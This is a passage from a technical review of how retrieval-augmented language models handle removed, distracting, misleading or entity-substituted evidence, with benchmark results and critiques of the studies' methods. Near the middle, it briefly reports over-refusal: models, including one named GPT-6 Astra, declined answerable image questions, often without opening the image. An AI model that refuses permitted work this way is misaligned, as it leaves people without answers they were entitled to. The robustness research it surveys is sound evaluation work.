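The confidence results are more informative about what the model did without its evidence. Confidence error is the gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Qwen's average error rose from 0.422 to 0.639 after removal and 0.667 after replacement, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0.309 to 0.408 and 0.418. A model that replied "Unknown" with zero confidence would have an error of zero. Qwen did this on a question about the county around Brown State Fishing Lake, but it can't have done so often. With 28.5% of answers correct and an average error of 0.639, its wrong answers must have had an average confidence of at least 0.5. If its correct answers had a confidence of 0.9, the average for its wrong answers would be about 0.85. Self-reported confidence is noisy, but these numbers don't fit a model that recognises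 when a passage is missing.

### Removing two supports together

Suppose a question has two supporting passages, A and B, and v(·) is the model's score with the passages in brackets. Then

drop without A = v(A, B) − v(B)

drop without both = v(A, B) − v(none) = (drop without A) + (v(B) − v(none))

A test that removes only A therefore does not measure what B can contribute alone. Scores of 1 and 0 show how much such a test can miss.

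| How the model gets the answer | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It needs both passages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It needs only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It knows the answer already | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, removing one passage at a time fails completely to show that the model depends on its context. Each deletion has no measured effect because the other passage still supplies the needed information. The bottom row has the same two zeros, but there the model ignores its context. Only removing both passages together distinguishes the two cases.

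Jain and Vedam ran this test with Qwen-3 8B on the 51 HotpotQA questions for which BM25 had found at least two supporting passages. Removing one supporting passage lowered average F1 by 0.205, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. For seven questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. For one of these, the model had to identify a book series from articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. It named the right series when it had either article, but a different one when both were removed.

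The paper interprets the gap between roughly 0.2 and 0.493 as a sign that passages interact, but most of it is more simply explained by different questions needing different passages. If half the questions in a set need only A and the other half need only B, each single removal causes an average drop of 0.5 and joint removal causes a drop of 1, even though the passages don't interact in any question. In the paper's own figures, the drop from joint removal exceeded the larger of the two single-removal drops by an average of only 0.046 per question, so the larger single drop must have averaged at least 0.447. Removing each supporting passage in turn and keeping the larger drop for each question would have recovered about nine-tenths of the joint effect.

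The main CUE-R experiment removes only one passage per question, so it can understate reliance on the retrieved text. It may remove the less important supporting passage, and it can't detect when either of two passages can support the answer without the other. The second problem affects 13.7% of questions, but with only 51 questions that share is uncertain (the Wilson interval is about 7% to 26%). The share would probably be larger in a company's files or a set of news reports, where many documents repeat the same facts. To test reliance there, a researcher would have to find and remove every passage that supports the answer.

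### When the context is sufficient

A model told to answer only from the context should abstain once all the supporting text is removed. Scoring this requires a rule for when the remaining text is enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one, so a passage with a wrong date is sufficient for a question about that date. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for naming Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

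A model can apply the rule without an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. It judged 55.4% of the contexts supplied with Musique, another multi-hop dataset, to be insufficient.

Models in that study abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Some of the decline is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models frequently gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. However, they sorted existing contexts instead of editing them, so the questions with insufficient context may also have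 been harder.

### Abstention after the evidence is removed

Editing the context removes that doubt. For the unanswerable task in *FaithEval* (2025), Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues had a language model rewrite contexts from ten question-answering datasets so that they no longer supported the answer. The model could add sentences to keep the text coherent. In one item, the question is whether more Dallas commuters used carpools or public transport in 2009, but the context gives these figures only for 2015. Human annotators agreed on more than 98% of the edits, which left about 2,400 items. The test prompt included an instruction to reply "unknown" if the context had no answer.

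All 18 models, the newest from September 2024, scored 13.6 to 68.4 points lower on these contexts than on the originals. Phi-3-medium had the largest fall, from 75.8% to 7.4%. Within a family, larger models did better. Asking for a short answer followed by an explanation helped, but the best score was only 71.8%.

A model that always replied "unknown" would get full marks on this task. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, therefore score each question twice, with and without the key evidence, and count how often a model gets both right. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, has 3,344 such pairs. The prompt tells the model to use only the context and to say "I don't know" if it is insufficient. Of the 39 open models tested, 35 were more prone to answer without support than to abstain with it. These are some of the results on the 1,000 multi-hop questions, in which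 an irrelevant fact replaces one supporting fact:

| Model | Answers without support | Abstains despite support | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.8% | 5.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking off | 41.3% | 4.4% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking on | 79.1% | 0.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking off | 47.0% | 3.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 32.2% | 5.5% | 55.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 19.6% | 52.6% | 22.4% |

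The multi-hop figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Two postgraduate students checked the edits in the other parts of the benchmark and rejected between a fifth and a quarter of them, but all 1,000 multi-hop items stayed in. Some of the sentences marked in HotpotQA aren't needed to answer the question, so a few of these contexts may still support the answer, and a model that finds it would lose a point for giving it.

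Models usually gave more unsupported answers with thinking on, meaning that they wrote out their reasoning before answering. This was true of ten of the twelve Qwen models tested with thinking both on and off, averaged over the whole benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards correct answers and treats abstention as a failure. They didn't test this explanation, and Qwen3.5-9B is a clear exception to the pattern. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with FaithEval's, because in FaithEval the explanation came after the answer.

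*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of defects, in six types: missing information, ambiguity, contradiction, false premises, the wrong level of detail and requests for opinions that facts can't settle. Each type has three intensities. At the lowest, the model should still answer, and at the other two it should refuse and give the code for the right type of defect. Four models wrote and checked the edits, and the researchers kept an edit only if all four approved it. Removing information was among the hardest edits for the models to write correctly, which suggests that deletions made by a language model need checking.

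The single-document part of RefusalBench has 1,600 items based on 100 questions from Natural Questions that all the leading models in the study could answer. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on this part, 73.0%. On the multi-document part, it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. These figures count a refusal only if the model gave the correct code, so they understate how often the models refused. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet think for up to 4,096 tokens raised its refusal accuracy by less than a percentage point.

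The models identified missing information more easily than any other type of defect. Part of that success may be an artefact, because they used the code for missing information as a catch-all. That code made up a quarter of all their responses, including many for ambiguous questions and questions with the wrong level of detail.

### What an answer without evidence means

PFaithBench counts a correct answer given after the evidence is removed as leakage from memory. Every model showed some leakage, and larger models usually showed more. The measure is an upper bound because it also counts lucky guesses and answers inferred from the remaining text. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also withholds evidence, and for this reason does not treat a verdict given without evidence as a clear-cut error.

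*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that in a system with several stages, a verdict of insufficient evidence may come from the model or from a validation rule that overrides it. The log therefore has to record the source of each abstention. Abstention can also depend on the earlier conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that when the evidence was neutral, a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered a Gemma model's abstention rate by 31.9 points, while a user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's by 41.3. The increase may come from the scoring, which counts a reply that the model can't confirm the claim as an abstention.

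Training can also produce abstention that has little to do with the evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on single-hop questions with sufficient context and multi-hop questions with insufficient context. The model then abstained on 96.7% of multi-hop questions when the context was insufficient, but answered none correctly when it was sufficient, because it had learned to recognise the type of question. When they trained it on both versions of each question, it abstained correctly on 81.9% and answered correctly on 76.4%. A test that only removes evidence would have ranked the first model higher.

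The closest evidence on the newest models comes from a test that doesn't involve retrieval. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about satellite images, including 12 questions without enough evidence to answer them. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 runs on these 12 questions, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in 5. Several of the newest models abstained too often on other questions. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer in 38.8% of runs on questions that asked it to recognise something in the images, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of those questions in all three attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time.

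## Replacing passages with irrelevant or misleading ones

A retriever that misses a relevant passage usually returns something else in its place. Researchers imitate this by swapping one passage for another. The swap keeps the number of passages the same but makes two changes at once, because the model loses evidence and gains text that may mislead it. Let A be the supporting passage, D its replacement, R the other passages and v(·) the model's score with the passages in brackets. Then

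loss from replacing A = v(A, R) − v(D, R) = [v(A, R) − v(R)] + [v(R) − v(D, R)]

The first bracket is the loss from deleting A, and the second is any further harm from D. Separating them requires a deletion run. Jain and Vedam ran both edits and found that related passages did almost no further harm.

Other researchers keep the evidence passage A, add an irrelevant or misleading passage D, and measure the loss as v(A, R) − v(A, D, R). The model should keep its answer because the evidence is still in the prompt. Adding D also lengthens the prompt and can move the evidence further from the question.

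### Choosing the other passage

The simplest replacements are random passages. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice et al., 2024) drew them from 21 million Wikipedia passages. A random passage is almost never about the question, so it tests whether a model can answer despite irrelevant text, but real retrievers rarely return anything so far off topic.

Passages similar to the question are more realistic replacements. Cuconasu and colleagues use the retriever's highest-ranked passages that lack the correct answer, which they call distracting. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a distracting passage might describe the horse of his first wife, Joséphine. Researchers usually check whether a passage contains the answer by searching for its exact wording, so they can mistake a passage that gives the answer in other words for a distracting one.

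A researcher can replace a passage with a similar one by finding its closest match in the collection or by editing the passage itself. In RARE, Zeng and colleagues delete the answer from the supporting passage and leave the rest, so the new text keeps the original's style and topic.

Misleading passages point towards a wrong answer. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, generated them with GPT-3.5. The model first wrote a sentence stating the correct answer, for example that Wilhelm Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. It then replaced the names with similar ones to produce a sentence about Jesse Douglas and the first Fields Medal, and expanded that sentence into a passage. The passage offers another name in a similar role without contradicting the correct answer. For a separate test, Park and Lee changed only the answer, so the new passage contradicted the others.

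### Random replacement in a whole system

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tracked random replacements through each stage of a small system. The test used 500 SQuAD questions and 20,958 paragraphs, cut into chunks of 80 or 140 tokens. The retriever returned two or five chunks, and each had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced with a random one. The program then packed the chunks into a prompt, up to about 452 tokens, and FLAN-T5-base, a small and now old model, wrote the answer.

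Hit@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the k chunks comes from the right paragraph. The figures are averages over four combinations of settings.

| Chance of replacement | Hit@k | Answer in prompt | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.672 | 0.421 | 0.548 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.604 | 0.373 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.541 | 0.339 | 0.442 |

The fall in Hit@k follows almost directly from the edit. If one chunk holds the evidence, the edit leaves it in place with a probability of 0.9 in the top row and 0.7 in the bottom row, so Hit@k should fall to 78% of its top-row value, and it fell to 79%.

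Packing has little effect by comparison. The answer is missing from the prompt for another 2% to 4% of questions, in some cases perhaps because a chunk didn't fit. This is a net figure, because the program counts any chunk that contains the answer's wording, even if it comes from the wrong paragraph. In one combination at 20%, more prompts contained the answer (0.608) than had a chunk from the right paragraph (0.592). Muthyam's "packing failure rate" also includes questions where retrieval had already failed, so it overstates the losses from packing.

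Dividing exact match by the share of prompts that contain the answer gives a rough measure of how well the generation stage works. The result is 0.63, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three rows. If nearly all the exact matches came from prompts that contained the answer, the model used the evidence equally well at every level of replacement. In that case, the random chunks lowered exact match by displacing the evidence and hardly distracted the model, so almost the whole loss is in the first bracket of the equation above.

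Muthyam gives no average for the same four combinations without replacement, but the unedited runs include one of them, with five chunks of 140 tokens. Its Hit@k was 0.850 and its exact match 0.454, compared with 0.706 and 0.380 when the program replaced 20% of chunks. The F1 scores are harder to compare. F1 exceeds exact match by 5 to 7 points in the published unedited results but by 10 to 13 in the edited ones, which suggests that the two sets were scored differently.

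Retrieving more text sometimes lowered accuracy even when no passages were replaced. With 120-token chunks, going from three chunks to five raised the share of prompts containing the answer from 0.766 to 0.818, but exact match fell from 0.496 to 0.196. Muthyam suggests that the model had too much context or that the program cut off part of the prompt. The second explanation seems more likely, because with 140-token chunks exact match rose from 0.260 with four chunks to 0.454 with five, and too much context would not produce that recovery. The question came after the context, so a prompt that ran over the 512-token limit may have lost the question.

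### Adding a passage beside the evidence

In 2023, Chen, Lin and colleagues published the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), an early test of added distractors. Performance fell when they raised the share of passages that were relevant to the question but lacked the answer, according to *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*.

In 2024, Park and Lee compared different kinds of added passage. They gave each model the five highest-ranked passages, then added one more, such as the sixth-ranked passage, a random passage or one generated to mislead. They measured the share of correct answers that stayed correct, which is 100% minus the fooled rate. The misleading passage did the most harm for all seven models, most of which have about 7 billion parameters, on all four datasets. On Natural Questions, the sixth-ranked passage did more harm than a random, unrelated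 one for five of the seven models.

The added passage caused errors more often when the original five passages lacked the answer and the model had correctly replied "unanswerable". When Park and Lee added a misleading passage for questions from Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini kept 90.9% of its correct answers to answerable questions but only 84.6% of its correct abstentions. With a random passage, it kept 97.3% and 92.9%. Mistral 7B kept 89.3% and 49.3% with the misleading passage, though the second figure is based on few questions because the model rarely abstained with the original passages.

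Replacement tests remove the evidence and insert a distractor in the same step. A test that only adds distractors beside good evidence will probably understate the distractors' effect.

### Ordinary search results

Researchers who write or select distractors may make them harder than the passages a retriever normally returns. The May 2025 version of *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* avoids this by using unedited search results from Wikipedia. It covers 1,500 questions, 500 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, a dataset whose answers draw on several sources. Two retrievers, BM25 and the embedding model BGE, return between 5 and 100 passages, which the language model receives in ranked, reversed or shuffled order.

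Let f(q, k, o) be 1 if a judge model accepts the answer to question q with k passages in order o, and 0 otherwise. f(q, 0) is the score without passages. The three measures are

no-degradation rate = share of all (q, k, o) with f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

size robustness = share of all (q, k, o) above the smallest k with f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) for every smaller size j

order robustness = average over q and k of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of f across the three orders

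All 11 models scored above 80% on every measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. These numbers sound better than they are, because a model can't lose an answer it never had. If a is a model's accuracy without passages and r is the share of those correct answers that survive retrieval, then

no-degradation rate = 1 − a(1 − r)

A model that can answer 30% of the questions but loses half of those correct answers scores 85%, as does a model that can answer 60% and loses a quarter. A model that is always wrong scores 100% on all three measures. This helps explain why Llama 3.1 8B appeared more robust than the 70B version, which had more correct answers to lose.

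The order measure is stricter. If one of the three orders gives a different result from the other two, σ is 0.47 and the question scores 0.06. A score of 90% therefore means order affected correctness in about 11% of the combinations of question and size.

Mistral Large was more accurate than o3-mini without passages but less accurate with them. Retrieval lowered its score, and it did worse with passages than without them on about 14% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate with retrieval as GPT-4o and o3-mini but less robust. Those two OpenAI models did best with the highest-ranked passage first, while the other nine did best with it last, next to the question. Adding a model's own closed-book answer to the prompt as a draft increased robustness but sometimes limited the gain from retrieval. Asking the model to pick out the relevant passages first didn't help.

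RARE combines ordinary search results with edited passages, using company filings, economic surveys and reports on housing programmes. Zeng and colleagues delete the answer from a passage, or translate the passage into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the answer. They also test models on the top three passages from each of three retrievers. Their main experiment covers 6,000 questions and nine models. Each score is the share of cases in which the model met their standard of robustness.

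Scores for edited passages ranged from 0.363 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.506 for Llama 3.1 70B. Scores for edited questions were higher, between 0.549 and 0.645. Only seven models scored lowest on edited passages, although Zeng and colleagues conclude that these passages consistently produce the lowest scores. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower with ordinary search results (0.337 and 0.351) than with edited passages (0.472 and 0.395).

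The prompt may also lower the scores for edited passages. Like Fasolino's prompt, it restricts the model to the context, so a model that follows it fails RARE's standard whenever it has memorised the deleted answer. The effect may be small, since many of the questions concern recent figures that the models probably hadn't memorised.

### When retrieval is worse than none

Some document collections contain a lot of misleading text before anyone edits them. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind RARE) introduces RAGuard, a benchmark built from such text. It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 posts from the discussion site Reddit. The model has to label each claim true or false. The prompts include a warning that the context may be unrelated or wrong.

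To sort the posts, GPT-4 judged each claim using only one post. The researchers labelled the post supporting if the verdict was right and misleading if it was wrong. GPT-4 could also call a post unrelated, and did so for 72.5% of them. This table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No posts | Top post | Top five posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
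| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

Every model did best without posts. o4-mini lost less than a percentage point with them, which could be chance, but DeepSeek R1 lost 12 points with five posts. Llama 2 still fell from 50.6% to 37.2% on the posts linked to each claim when it used Corrective RAG, which scores the retrieved text and searches the web when the score is low.

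These results are compatible with the high robustness scores on Wikipedia. Only 36.1% of RAGuard's claims have at least one supporting post, so the retriever often had nothing useful to find. RAGuard shows that retrieving from a poor collection can hurt performance, and a system that searches political discussions may well be using such a collection.

The last column is harder to interpret. The researchers chose these posts because GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict with them, so low scores are expected, at least from similar models. The misleading label also doesn't show that the post caused the error, since GPT-4 might have misjudged the claim without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly agreed with GPT-4's supporting and misleading labels on a subset, so the labels aren't specific to GPT-4. But only 788 claims have a misleading post, and a fair comparison would need each model's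 accuracy on those claims without posts.

In a human comparison on 64 items, two people with little political knowledge did better with the posts, and two experts did about equally well with and without them. Four people are too few to establish that humans resist such text better than models do.

### Can irrelevant text help?

Cuconasu and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding random passages could improve accuracy. They gave each model the passage known to contain the answer, called the gold passage, and up to 18 others. In the "near" arrangement the gold passage came last, next to the question, and in the "far" arrangement it came first. Llama 2 7B's accuracy depended heavily on details like these.

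| Passages added | Distracting, gold near | Random, gold near | Random, gold far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.486 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 0.522 | 0.311 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 0.561 | 0.311 |
| 14 | 0.412 | 0.586 | 0.353 |

The first random passage lowered accuracy by eight points. Accuracy recovered with more random passages, and with 14 it was two points above the starting level. MPT, another 7-billion-parameter model, gained about eight points but started at an accuracy of only 0.215. Phi-2 gained slightly with one or two random passages and lost accuracy with eight, and Falcon 7B never gained.

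The paper's best-known figure, a gain of up to 35%, comes from a different experiment, in which Llama 2 received ordinary search results with no guarantee of a gold passage. The gain is relative, since adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised accuracy from 0.187 to 0.253, or about seven percentage points. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text might keep the model's attention from concentrating on too few tokens, but they did not fully explain the effect.

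*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) also reports benefits from noise. It divides noise into seven types, some beneficial and some harmful, and attributes the benefits to clearer reasoning, more standardised answers and greater confidence. The paper describes this analysis as preliminary. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues object that the noise in its benchmark, NoiserBench, is artificial.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments of Cuconasu and colleagues and got nearly the same numbers. They then changed the conditions one at a time. The original prompt had an instruction to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained it, and the program stopped the model after 15 tokens. Llama models often used up those tokens before reaching the answer. When asked where the surname Mora comes from, one named the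 document that contained the answer but was cut off before giving it. Others replied "NO-RES" even though the answer was in the prompt.

The new conditions used each model's chat format, allowed 100 tokens and replaced the instruction. Prompt 1 requires an answer from the documents. Prompt 2 asks for a short answer and lets the model reply that it is unsure. Each cell gives accuracy with the gold passage alone, followed by accuracy with 14 random passages before it.

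| Model | Original conditions | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.609 → 0.610 | 0.813 → 0.789 | 0.773 → 0.723 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.146 → 0.679 | 0.870 → 0.851 | 0.802 → 0.798 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 → 0.724 | 0.857 → 0.844 | 0.825 → 0.818 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.713 → 0.686 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.786 → 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.596 → 0.523 | 0.871 → 0.868 | 0.761 → 0.784 |

The apparent 53-point gain for Llama 3 under the original conditions is an artefact. With the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. Adding passages happened to suppress this, and so did changing the prompt. Under Prompt 1, no model gained more than a trivial amount.

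Several differences could explain why some researchers found a benefit and others didn't:

- **Position.** Random passages hurt Llama 2 badly when the gold passage was far from the question. Position therefore limits the original claim, but it can't explain the new results, because Mazuryk and colleagues used the near arrangement throughout their new tests.
- **Type of passage.** RGB's noise was on topic and Cuconasu's helpful noise was random, so their results are compatible. Cuconasu and colleagues themselves found that distracting passages hurt. This doesn't explain the failed gains in 2026 either, since those tests also used random passages.
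- **Model.** Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 lost accuracy even under the original conditions, so the model matters.
- **Numerical precision.** Cuconasu and colleagues compressed their models to 4 bits. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that compression wasn't the main cause, and MPT did gain at 16 bits. But Llama 2 didn't. In their separate test of precision, its 16-bit score fell from 0.609 to 0.536 with 14 random passages, while the compressed version rose from 0.565 to 0.573.
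- **Prompt and output limit.** These had the largest effect. Raising the limit to 100 tokens while keeping the original instruction still left Llama 2 with a gain of 14 points, from 0.547 to 0.689. More than half of its wrong answers with the gold passage alone contained "NO-RES". The gain disappeared when the researchers removed that option.

The gains that remained after the researchers fixed the format and the length limit all occurred with prompts that let the model decline to answer. Llama 2 gained 14 points, Llama 3 gained three with the original instruction, and Qwen2.5 gained two with Prompt 2. Random passages may have made these models decline less often. Declining less often always looks like an improvement here, because every prompt contained the gold passage, but it would produce more wrong answers on questions without evidence. This explanation is only partial, because Mistral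 and Falcon3 could also decline under Prompt 2 and didn't gain.

The scoring may also hide some harm. A response counts as correct if it contains the answer anywhere, and 100 tokens are enough to copy much of a passage. A model could therefore score well under Prompt 1 by copying, even if it has trouble picking out the answer.

The evidence against a general benefit is strong for prompts that contain the gold passage but weaker for ordinary search results, where the 35% gain occurred. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced that gain with Llama 2 under the original conditions but didn't repeat the experiment with better prompts or newer models. They didn't rerun NoiserBench either, so its claims about other kinds of noise still need a similar check.

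## Substituting named entities and values

Entity substitution changes the evidence itself, whereas adding irrelevant passages tests whether a model can find evidence among other text. If the answer stays the same after a substitution, the model may have ignored the passage or may have read and rejected it. Much of the research since 2021 tries to distinguish these two explanations.

### How the edit works

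Longpre and colleagues set out a procedure that many later researchers have reused. It takes a question q, its answer a and a passage c that contains the answer, and produces an edited pair (a′, c′):

1. Run a program that recognises named entities. Keep the question only if its answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location.
2. Choose a substitute a′ according to a fixed policy.
3. Replace every mention of a in the passage with a′.
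4. Ask q again with the edited passage, and record whether the model gives a, a′ or something else.

The substitution policy determines what the test measures. In one example, the question is who you meet at the gates of heaven, and the passage describes Saint Peter guarding the gates.

| Policy | Source of the substitute | Example | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
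| Same type | Another answer of that type in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | An entity of that type with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Different type | An answer of another type | The United Nations | 16% | Not rated |

The last two columns come from human graders, who saw 80 to 100 examples for each policy. For fluency, they judged whether the substitute was grammatical in context. For correctness, they highlighted the words that answered the question, and the researchers checked these against the intended answer. Neither rating measures whether the passage is believable, so a sentence in which the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven can still be rated fluent.

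Replacing a name with an alias serves as a control, because both names are correct and the model has no conflict to resolve. If the substitute is an entity of a different type, the passage becomes absurd, so a model may have good reason to keep its old answer.

The types are broad, so even a substitute of the same type can be nonsense. One edited passage gave the number of farmers in the United States as "1000 sq metres". When asked how many farmers there were, the model answered 757,900, the passage's figure for agricultural workers.

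### Early models that kept the old answer

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a text generator, on either Natural Questions or NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, with one retrieved passage per question. They then tested it on the passage known to contain the answer, either unchanged or with the answer replaced by another of the same type.

The Natural Questions model rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and it reverted to the original answer in up to 20%. The NewsQA model gave the substitute even less often and reverted in up to 75% of cases. Larger models also reverted more often. On questions that T5 had seen in training, or whose answers it had seen, the memorisation ratio (the share of original answers among all answers that were either the original or the substitute) rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

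These models are old and small and were trained specifically for this task, so the percentages are weaker evidence about current systems than the pattern across question types. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in that set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not, so the memory that competed with the passage came largely from the task training.

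Many answers matched neither the original value nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these from the same-type test and found that nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, when an edited passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another fifth were the original or the substitute in slightly different words, which exact-match scoring missed. In the alias control, at least 15% of answers also matched neither value, so some of the disruption comes from rewording alone.

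The type of value also mattered. On familiar questions, when a word or name replaced a date or number, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time, apparently because the new value could not be an answer to the question. Longpre and colleagues point out that this gives some accidental protection against obviously false text.

### Several passages, only some of them edited

Most systems give the reader more than one passage. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a version of T5 that can combine up to 100 retrieved passages. When they replaced the answer in every passage, the memorisation ratio on Natural Questions was 3.6%, compared with 14.1% for a FiD model trained and tested with one passage.

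Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of passages, but their own results show that it came from training. A model trained on 100 passages and then given only one had a ratio of 1.5%. A single retrieved passage contained the answer for 48.5% of the questions, and 100 passages contained it for 88.7%. If half of the training passages lack the answer, a model has to learn to find answers elsewhere. The T5 experiments support this explanation, since training on lower-ranked passages raised the ratio and training on passages known to contain the answer lowered it.

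Chen and colleagues then edited only some of the passages that mentioned the answer. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages mentioned it. The first pair of columns below covers questions that also appear in AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, and the second pair covers questions whose answers were absent from the training data.

| Share of passages edited | Original | Substitute | Original, unfamiliar answers | Substitute, unfamiliar answers |
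|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.9% | 6.4% | 67.4% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 51.8% | 24.7% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| 75% | 27.9% | 43.0% | 21.9% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 65.3% | 0.0% | 68.1% |

The model favors the original name over the substitute, as the rows for 25% and 75% show. When a quarter of the passages contain the original, the model answers with it 27.9% of the time, but when a quarter contain the substitute, it answers with the substitute only 6.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its memory to break ties between passages.

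Another explanation is that random substitutes read badly. One edit put "Heartbreak Hotel" in place of the team that the Lions played on Thanksgiving, and a reader with no memory of the match might still prefer a football team. To check, Chen and colleagues used real alternatives, such as the answer to another reading of an ambiguous question. In the main text, they report that this reduced the preference for the original answer, but in the appendix they report more original answers. They attribute the discrepancy to differences in how many of the answers appeared in the model's training data. Among unfamiliar answers, with half the passages edited, the memorisation ratio was 61.8% against random names and 55.1% against real alternatives, where 50% would be an even split. Implausible names may therefore account for about half of the preference, though the 55.1% figure comes from roughly 100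 questions.

Which passages the researcher edits can matter more than how many. Editing a random 25% of the passages changed about 8% of the answers, but editing the 25% that the retriever or the model's attention ranked highest changed about 30%. When Chen and colleagues left the original name only in the passage that received the most attention, the model gave that name for 41.3% of the questions and the substitute for 33.1%, even though most of the other relevant passages contained the substitute. A log of the dose should therefore include the rank of each edited passage.

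Adopting a substitute doesn't show that a model has understood the passage, either. Chen and colleagues also negated the sentences that contained the answer, for example by writing that the 1995 Bills "did not win" their division. Even when they negated every such sentence, the 100-passage model still gave the original answer for 71.3% of the questions. It was evidently copying values of the right type from prominent passages, largely regardless of what the sentences meant.

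### When the edited passage contradicts itself

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, raised the more basic objection that changing only the answer leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the old one. In their example, "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the United States that also mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." A careful person might do the same, so an unchanged answer could reflect good judgement about an inconsistent text.

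Xie and colleagues compared such edits with coherent false passages. They first asked each model a question without context and had it write the background to its answer. For the edited version, they replaced the answer there with a random entity of the same type. For the coherent version, they chose a false answer and had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting it. They kept only passages that a separate model classified as supporting their answers, and dropped questions on which the model changed its answer when shown its own background text. Finally, the model chose between its earlier answer, the false one and "uncertain".

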